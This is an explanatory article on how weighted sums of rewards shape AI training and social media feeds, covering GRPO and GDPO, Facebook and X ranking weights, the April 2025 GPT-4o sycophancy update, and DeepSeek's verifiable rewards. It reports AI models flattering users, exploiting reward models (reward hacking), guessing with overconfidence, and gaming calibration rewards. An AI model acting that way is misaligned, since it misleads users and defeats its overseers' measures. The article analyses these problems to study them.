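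Dynamic weighting changes the weights according to how training is going. In the more flexible of Lu and colleagues' two methods, all the weights start equal. For each batch of responses, the method computes the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve each quality. A quality gains weight if its direction agrees with the combined direction for all the qualities and there is still a lot to gain from it. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Computing these separate directions takes extra computation, which Lu and colleagues reduce by using only the model's middle layers. They designed the method for cases where nobody has stated any priorities, so the priorities come from what the model can currently learn.

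### Choosing before or after seeing the options

Developers can also put off setting priorities by training many policies, discarding any that another policy beats on one quality and at least matches on the others, and then choosing from the rest. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares this with setting priorities in advance and argues that both approaches reliably find policies on the Pareto front. The choice between them therefore has to be justified by values other than finding good trade-offs, such as precise control over the trade-off, the ability to adapt to new data, and computational efficiency. On this view, tractability is a legitimate reason to choose a method, but developers have to weigh it against the other values.

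Whether people choose the weights before or after seeing the options affects who sets the priorities. Engineers who fix the weights before training commit everyone to exchange rates between objectives before anyone knows the consequences. With a map of the options, a hospital board or a regulator could see that giving up one point of accuracy would halve the gap between two groups of patients, and decide accordingly. Champion thinks that clear requirements justify setting priorities in advance, while a map helps people who can't state their preferences precisely. The map may show a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. But people choosing from the map can consider only the objectives its designers decided to measure.

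Mapping the front with weighted sums takes many more training runs as objectives are added. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 runs, three require 66 and five require 1,001. Averaging the parameters of specialist models takes much less compute, but in Jiang and colleagues' summarization test it covered far less of the front than training separately for each weight. Champion reports that methods that search for many trade-offs at once map the front more efficiently, while a weighted sum or a constraint is the most efficient way to find a single policy.

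### Adding rewards before normalizing them

The way an algorithm processes a weighted sum can change the effect of the weights. Developers usually add several rewards together before GRPO normalizes the total within each group of answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA showed in *GDPO* that normalizing the total erases differences between combinations of rewards.

Suppose the model writes two answers and can earn one point for correctness and one for staying within a length limit. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, normalizing the total reward gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second earns both points, the advantages are still −1 and +1, so training reinforces it no more strongly than before. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −2 and +2 in the second case. (NVIDIA's formula for the standard deviation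 makes all these numbers about 30% smaller.) GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

The order of operations can also change how answers rank within a group of four.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
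| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple proved in *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions, that the same thing happens with rewards that can take any value. When the other answers stay the same, GRPO gives the same advantage to every combination of rewards with the same total. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat equal totals alike. If a developer thinks that a correct answer and a short one are equally valuable, the first three answers should be treated alike, as they are in the fifth column.

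GDPO still uses a weighted sum, but it divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group. This gives more weight to goals that the model rarely or almost always meets, just as GRPO's division gives more weight to questions that the model rarely or almost always gets right. In the table, correctness counts for more because only one answer in four was correct. If 15 out of 16 answers are short enough, length still has about twice the weight of a reward that half the answers earn.

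Liu and colleagues report better results with GDPO than with GRPO in most of their tests. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 0% correct formatting. On mathematics, GDPO kept more answers within the length limit, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks.

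They also tested whether developers can set priorities by adjusting the weights. When they reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, because the model could learn to be brief much more easily than to be correct. On the harder problems, a clear change appeared only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

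| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional version adds the correctness reward to the product of the two rewards. A short wrong answer earns nothing, so brevity can no longer make up for an error. The change requires no extra computation or data. AIME has only 30 problems, so chance may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

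### Whether costlier methods do better

In 2022 the evidence favoured simple sums. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues studied networks that learn several tasks at once, such as recognizing 40 attributes in photographs of faces (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). A plain sum needs only one slope calculation, while specialized methods calculate a separate slope for each task, which can multiply time and memory by the number of tasks. They found that no specialized method consistently beat the plain sum once they added standard techniques against overfitting. They also described a review from about the same time, in which Xin and colleagues argued that well-tuned weights could match the specialized methods.

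These results are good evidence that weighted sums spread partly because they worked. They are weaker evidence about values, because the specialized methods mostly tried to minimize the same sum more effectively. On one benchmark, Kurin and colleagues measured success by average accuracy across tasks, which, like a weighted sum, lets a gain on one task offset a loss on another.

More recent studies of language models report gains from changing the weights during training. In one test by Lu and colleagues, this matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best fixed weights while cutting the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. With a different training algorithm, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.2%, and with a third it was one point below the best fixed setting. They tried only three sets of fixed weights, so better-tuned ones might do as well. The gains were small when shorter answers were necessarily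 less accurate, as with some Llama and Ministral models.

Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights during training by pointing out that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. But mixing policies removes those parts, at least for average rewards, so changing the weights probably helps because some qualities are quicker to learn than others. During training, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

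Lu and Jiang (2026) show in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* how easy goals can displace hard ones. Suppose an answer gets one point each for being correct, short and clear. If 10% of answers are correct but long and unclear, 50% are wrong but short and clear, and the rest score 0, the average score is 1.1. Correct answers score only 1, so training makes them less likely. In general, a small training step improves a quality if responses that score higher on it also tend to have higher totals.

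Researchers compared nine ways of combining rewards, including Chebyshev scalarization, multipliers and dynamic weights. In 19 of 30 training runs on mathematics problems, accuracy fell well below its peak while another quality improved. The problem affected most methods on two older Qwen models, but only the fixed weighted sum on a newer one. On one of the older models, accuracy with equal weights ended at about 36%, compared with 54% when the researchers trained for accuracy alone. The Chebyshev and multiplier methods ended at 44%, but produced responses three to four times as long as those from COVER, the researchers' own method.

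COVER raises a quality's weight when its link with the total reward becomes too weak. With the most aggressive setting, final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%, and accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Lu and Jiang do not report whether fixing accuracy's weight at 74% from the start would have worked as well, a comparison needed in light of Xin and colleagues' argument.

COVER also failed on a summarization task with rewards for coverage and faithfulness to the source. Under equal weights, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, because a nearly empty summary contains few errors. Faithfulness rose while coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and COVER did not prevent this. Counting faithfulness only when a summary covers the main points would remove the reward for nearly empty summaries, but none of the nine methods compared does this.

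## Weighted sums in deployed products

Weighted sums also determine which posts billions of people see on social media. Companies have changed the weights many times, and leaked documents and published code show some of the results. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days, may be a similar case.

### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so the platform scores each post separately for each user. For user $u$ and post $p$, the score is

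$$S(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,p),$$

where $a$ is an action such as liking or replying, $P(a\mid u,p)$ is the predicted chance that this user will take it, and $w_a$ is its weight. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the formula for the Knight First Amendment Institute when Twitter published its version in 2023, and described it as the kind that most major platforms use.

On X, as Twitter is now called, the process goes roughly like this, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the company's published code:

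1. Collect a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. Use a model trained on past behaviour to make about sixty predictions for each post.
3. Multiply each prediction by its weight and add up the results.
4. Adjust the scores, keep the best 50 posts and show about 35.

Platforms already record clicks, so engagement data costs them almost nothing extra. Ziv Epstein, who studies X's feed, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main metric because it is "easy to measure". This is an outsider's explanation, and commercial interest is at least as plausible, since platforms earn money from people's attention.

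Computation also seems to have influenced the design. X's model scores each post without considering the other candidates, so X can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them when someone refreshes the feed. But this treats the value of a feed as the sum of its posts' separate values, so eight similar posts by one author could all rank near the top. X therefore corrects the scores afterwards. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Another step gives up some of the total score for variety.

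### Facebook's reaction weights

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. In public, Facebook said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

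Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. Its staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping the like button and so showed a stronger response. The company also tended to give new features high weights to encourage people to use them. Facebook drew on experiments to choose the weights for the first half of 2018, according to an internal note that the broadcaster KVIA described. It used the experiments to predict how many more original posts people would write if they received more likes, comments or reactions. On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15.

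These reasons concern activity on the site, not computing. Tractability entered the formula separately, because the score also took into account how much computing each post required.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of reacting to it with love. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a political rumour and a 3% chance of reacting to it with anger. The table applies Facebook's successive weights to these invented chances, with a like always worth 1.

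| Period | Love | Angry | Photo's score | Rumour's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.040 |

The rumour ranks first as long as a reaction is worth more than three likes. Cutting the weight of every reaction equally, to below three likes, puts the photo first without anyone having to judge that anger is worse than love.

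Facebook's staff debated that judgement for years. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Some employees proposed lower weights for the reactions most common on such posts. One called this an easy fix that would raise fewer policy concerns than identifying toxic comments, which was technically difficult. Tractability, in the sense of engineering effort, was therefore an argument for changing the weights. The plan still required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values. Facebook dropped the plan's worldwide expansion at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

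In 2020 further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users were as active as before.

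This is unusually direct evidence that changing a weight in a deployed product changed what people saw. It is less clear how much of the change came from the anger reaction's weight alone. In September, Facebook also made the love and sad reactions worth two likes each, and in the same round of changes it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. Merrill and Oremus do not describe how the data scientists separated these effects.

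Critics thought that the coverage itself was misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline and illustration suggested Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. The article did mention the equal weights near the top, but Techdirt's writer missed this on a first reading. (Techdirt's own version has an error too. It says that only anger fell to four likes in 2018, while Merrill and Oremus report that all the reactions did.)

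The numbers support part of this criticism. People clicked angry 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for love and 63 billion for like. At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But a small share of the total can determine how particular posts rank, as it does for the rumour in the table. The angry clicks were also concentrated on the posts that Facebook's safety staff were trying to limit.

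With equal weights, the formula also counted each angry reaction as a reason to show the user more of the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to express dislike with that reaction, so anyone who followed his advice would get more of what they disliked.

### Scores without a ceiling

One of Facebook's problems came from the way it combined numbers. When its systems classified a post as harmful, they could cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually moved a post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was enough to rank first even after being halved. An employee wrote that it was a "scary thought" that civic demotions might not be working.

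Facebook wanted more people to stream, and its weight for live video could reach 600. According to one document, this weight caused several low-quality videos to spread very rapidly. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight at 60.

Two Facebook researchers argued for firm limits some months before the riot. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) objected to relying on any single number to decide how algorithms should treat people. They noted that people disagree about values, that some try to exploit the system, and that nobody can predict all the consequences. Prohibitions and quick reactions to problems can then be more reliable, they argued, than searching for the best score, unless too many people test the limits. Their model was the legal system, which forbids certain acts and does not try to calculate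 the best life for everyone.

Kloumann and Tygert give an example from statistics. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities, each with an error variance of 1, and gets 1, 2 and 2. If the goal is a small expected total squared error, a method by James and Stein does better than reporting the measurements as they are. It shrinks all three towards zero, here to 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. If the third measurement were 10, the first estimate would be 0.99 instead of 0.89, even though the quantities are unrelated. Kloumann and Tygert call this bizarre and blame the decision to add the errors together. A statistician could answer that the method does what it is meant to do, which is to reduce the expected total error. Both views imply that a total is a poor goal for someone who cares about each quantity separately.

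Kloumann and Tygert also use tractability as an argument against single objectives. They write that designing a complete set of rules that is optimal by a measure everyone could accept "must be utterly intractable". They concede that any behaviour can be described as maximizing something. For instance, a function could equal 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else, but nobody can use such a function to make decisions. They also accept that a single number may be enough for a simple device such as a robot vacuum cleaner. They argue against using a scalar objective alone, which leaves room for a weighted sum within firm limits.

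### The weights Twitter and X published

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan. It published the weights in a separate file from the code it released in March 2023, because engineers adjusted them too often to store them in the code. Social Media Today listed the positive weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with.

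Narayanan approved of two features of the formula. Predicted negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by saying what they did not want. The formula also did not seem to count pauses over a tweet. Narayanan argued that counting pauses would promote posts that people can't help staring at but would never share.

X has since released much more. Its repository, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (xAI, 2026), at first contained mostly a demonstration version of the ranking model. On 13 August 2026 the company added the production code and the working weights, with artificial data in place of users' records. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most complete list of the weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds the weight on viewing time.

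| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

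Readers quickly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a comment to the code explaining why this is wrong. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will do something, so even 500 actual reports subtract nothing directly from a post's score. Those reports can train the model to predict more reports from people with similar behaviour, but only if they come from people who saw the post in their home feed.

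The weight on reports is large because reports are rare. X's developers wrote that the average predicted chance of a report is more than 1,000 times lower than that of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds $0.5\times0.05=0.025$ to the score, and the possible report subtracts $234\times0.00005=0.012$. If the viewer instead has a 0.1% chance of reporting the post, the possible report subtracts 0.234, far more than the possible like adds.

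If the predictions are accurate, using the formula across many viewers means giving up as many as 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report. Choosing that ratio is a value judgement, even if the developers' purpose was to make a rare signal count.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in a single weight is easy to misread. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick, a user who checks every release, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. But the weight on likes had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. Because Mick still lists copied links at 20, the same penalty rose from the equivalent of 2.2 copied links to 2.8.

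You can't tell from published weights how many people will see a post. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. The effect on audience size depends on competing posts and on how users respond, and only the company could measure it by experiment.

### What people click and what they say they want

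A platform could use the best possible weights for predicting engagement and still show people posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking with those users would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both.

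The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Milli and colleagues also examined ranking tweets by users' stated preferences, which would reduce anger and partisan hostility but might show users more content that they already agree with. A platform would have to ask users for these preferences, whereas it can record clicks without asking.

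X's ranking showed a similar pattern more recently. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and dominance, and compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. However, a person's general values may not show which posts they want to see. Someone who values tolerance, for example, may want to see intolerant posts in order to answer them.

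Epstein points to replies as a likely cause, since the formula gives them much more weight than likes and people often reply in anger. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions in the study. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed, saying in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of ragebait. X had since given replies to friends' posts what he called a 15-fold boost, which he claimed cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

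The published code contains what is probably the same change, but smaller than Bier described. When two people follow each other and the post is original, the code quadruples the reply weight from the usual 5 to 20. A change like this could work by replacing strangers' arguments with friends' posts, but Bier gave no data, and Engadget's reporter saw no improvement.

X has also been trying to change the signals. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem designed to provoke replies, and that its code describes a rule under which predicted replies to these posts add nothing to their score. The public code omits one switch, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is active. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post.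 Finishing a long article may be a better sign of interest than an angry reply, but ranking by viewing time can also favor the posts Narayanan worried about, which people stare at but wouldn't share.

### Field tests of other ranking rules

Researchers outside the companies can test a different ranking by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind on X with 1,256 participants. People who saw less content expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more of it felt colder. Neither reranking significantly affected how often participants reposted or liked posts.

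Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the US presidential election of 2024. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which stayed in place for up to six months:

- The first moved up posts that a classifier rated as "bridging", meaning that they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
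- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

Stray and colleagues analysed the five alternatives together, as planned, and found that on average they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This effect is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants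 also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other side did not change measurably.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, found no effect on polarization, so changing the ranking does not always change attitudes. Stray and colleagues could also alter feeds only on desktop computers. They mostly reordered or replaced the 30 to 50 posts the platform had already selected, so the engagement formula still strongly influenced every feed.

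Two of the five alternatives reduced polarization significantly on their own: the added news and the ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones. That ranking scored each post by the average of its positive ratings minus the average of its negative ratings, which is also a weighted sum. Unlike the platforms' formulas, it used signals that describe what a post contains instead of predicting what a user will click. Together with Facebook's experience after setting the weight for anger to zero, this suggests that feeds can improve considerably while still using weighted sums. Using content signals takes more computation, because a classifier or language model has to process the posts.

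### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

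OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each response by several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

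OpenAI does not say how it combined the signals, what weights it used, or what the primary signal measured. The phrase "relative weighting" fits a weighted sum but also other methods, so treating the episode as a failure of a weighted sum is an inference.

Invented scores show how such a failure could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary signal has a weight of 1. The last column assumes both answers are equally likely before training and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1.

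| Weight on thumbs | Candid total | Flattering total | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2% |

The flattering answer scores highest once the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third. A developer can cause this just by adding a signal that usually helps and giving it slightly too much weight, without ever deciding that flattery is good.

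Replacing the sum with a formula that rewards balance, such as the product or the minimum of the two scores, would not help here. The product is 0.24 for the candid answer and 0.54 for the flattering one, and the minimum is 0.3 against 0.6, so the flattering answer wins under both formulas. A rule that rejects any answer scoring below 0.7 on the primary signal would choose the candid answer regardless of the weight on thumbs. A better second signal would also favor the candid answer. If users rated the advice a month later and gave the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4, the candid answer would win at every weight.

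OpenAI added the thumbs signal because it is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users also provide the data for free, but OpenAI does not mention this as a motive. The episode does not prove that the thumbs signal was responsible, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and restoring the old version reversed all of these changes at once.

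The tests before release had a weakness similar to that of the new signal. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the model.

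Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with behaviour and personality would be able to block a release even when the measured results look good. This limit is outside the reward, much as Kloumann and Tygert had recommended, so a high score elsewhere can't compensate for a serious fault. OpenAI also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in its feedback. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, because the company has to wait for the data and then work out which of a user's many conversations affected it.

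## Training on what can be checked automatically

Long-term satisfaction is slow to measure, but a program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem immediately. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks instead of a reward model. The developer collects problems with known answers, and a program compares the policy's final answers with them. For code, the program runs each attempt against a set of tests. An algorithm such as GRPO then trains the policy on the results.

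*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without first training it on step-by-step solutions written by people. The reward added two scores with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right markers. During training, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why DeepSeek chose rules

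DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. The first is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward. DeepSeek had seen this with learned reward models in long training runs. The second is that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the rest of the process. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives similar reasons, calling rule-based rewards accurate, harder to game, and straightforward to define.

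DeepSeek's evidence for the first reason comes from its reward model for helpfulness. During training, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Using an automatic checker instead of an existing reward model saves only a little computation during training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model twice on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. Training took 2.6 hours with the checker and 3.0 hours with the reward model. Most of the saving from automatic checking probably comes from not having to collect preference data and retrain.

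Tractability more clearly influenced which tasks DeepSeek included. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests ran too slowly. As a result, R1 was little better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model. Engineering effort can loosen these limits. For example, a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, though not one written in ordinary prose.

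### What the check leaves out

Using RLVR implies a judgement that training effort should go to qualities that are easy to test automatically. Two correct answers earn the same reward even if one is clear and the other is unreadable. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek pursued readability partly by rewarding the share of words in the intended language, which a program can count. This share is a proxy for readability, since a text can be entirely in English and still be confusing. In a test on a smaller model, the extra reward slightly reduced coding performance, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable answers.

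### Gains on checkable and uncheckable tasks

DeepSeek's results at each stage show that the benefits spread unevenly. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, automatic checks only | 77.9% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| New start from readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
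| More examples, including writing | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Final stage, with reward models added | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

In the third row, the AIME score rises by 15 points, but scores on the open-ended tests change little, and one falls. The largest open-ended gains in the later stages come when DeepSeek adds reward models. Part of these gains may reflect training for the test, because the helpfulness reward model learned from another DeepSeek model's judgements, which were made in Arena-Hard's format.

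The stages also differ in their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. To isolate it, Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training as an assistant, and varied the questions and the reward separately.

| Questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
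| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions, many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Every kind of training improved performance in mathematics by a similar amount. Training with a checker also greatly improved open-ended answers, but much less than training with a reward model did. On the web questions, replacing the checker with a reward model and changing nothing else added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Far more data did not close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3%.

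The order of training mattered too. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its Arena-Hard score barely changed.

Language models judged the open-ended answers, and they may score answers much as the reward model does. A second judge gave lower scores, but the reward model still came out ahead. The runs also lasted only 60 rounds of training, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, so the experiment doesn't test DeepSeek's main worry about what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for a long time.

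### Guessing and confidence

Rewarding only correct answers also encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing is always the better choice. *Writing-Zero* gives a formula with −1 for anything that doesn't match the known answer, but guessing still earns more on average because "I don't know" also earns −1.

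Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points and declining to answer costs nothing. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p-(1-p)c>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c=9$ it is 90%. This takes no extra computation, but someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, whereas the usual reward scores them the same.

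There is evidence that behaviour shifts in the expected direction. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models often stop declining questions after this training, and that more heavily trained models attempted far more factual questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that models become overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) push the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so their method trains the two separately. On mathematics and code, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with GRPO and much less overconfident.

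*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that rewarding calibration can itself encourage wrong answers, since a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. These studies are also weak evidence about honesty in ordinary conversation, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Rubrics for answers without a key

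A rubric extends automatic checking to tasks such as medical advice. It lists criteria for a good response to a particular question, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the response meets them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested two ways of turning these criteria into a reward. The explicit method judges each criterion separately and adds up fixed points:

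$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Ordinary RLVR is the special case where the only criterion is a correct answer. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In the implicit method, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

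One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. Suppose a simplified rubric has one essential criterion (a safe dose), two important ones (the calculation and the use of the patient's measurements) and one optional one (an explanation of the condition). A response that recommends an unsafe dose but meets the other three criteria scores $1.7/2.7=0.63$, while one that gives only the safe dose scores 0.37.

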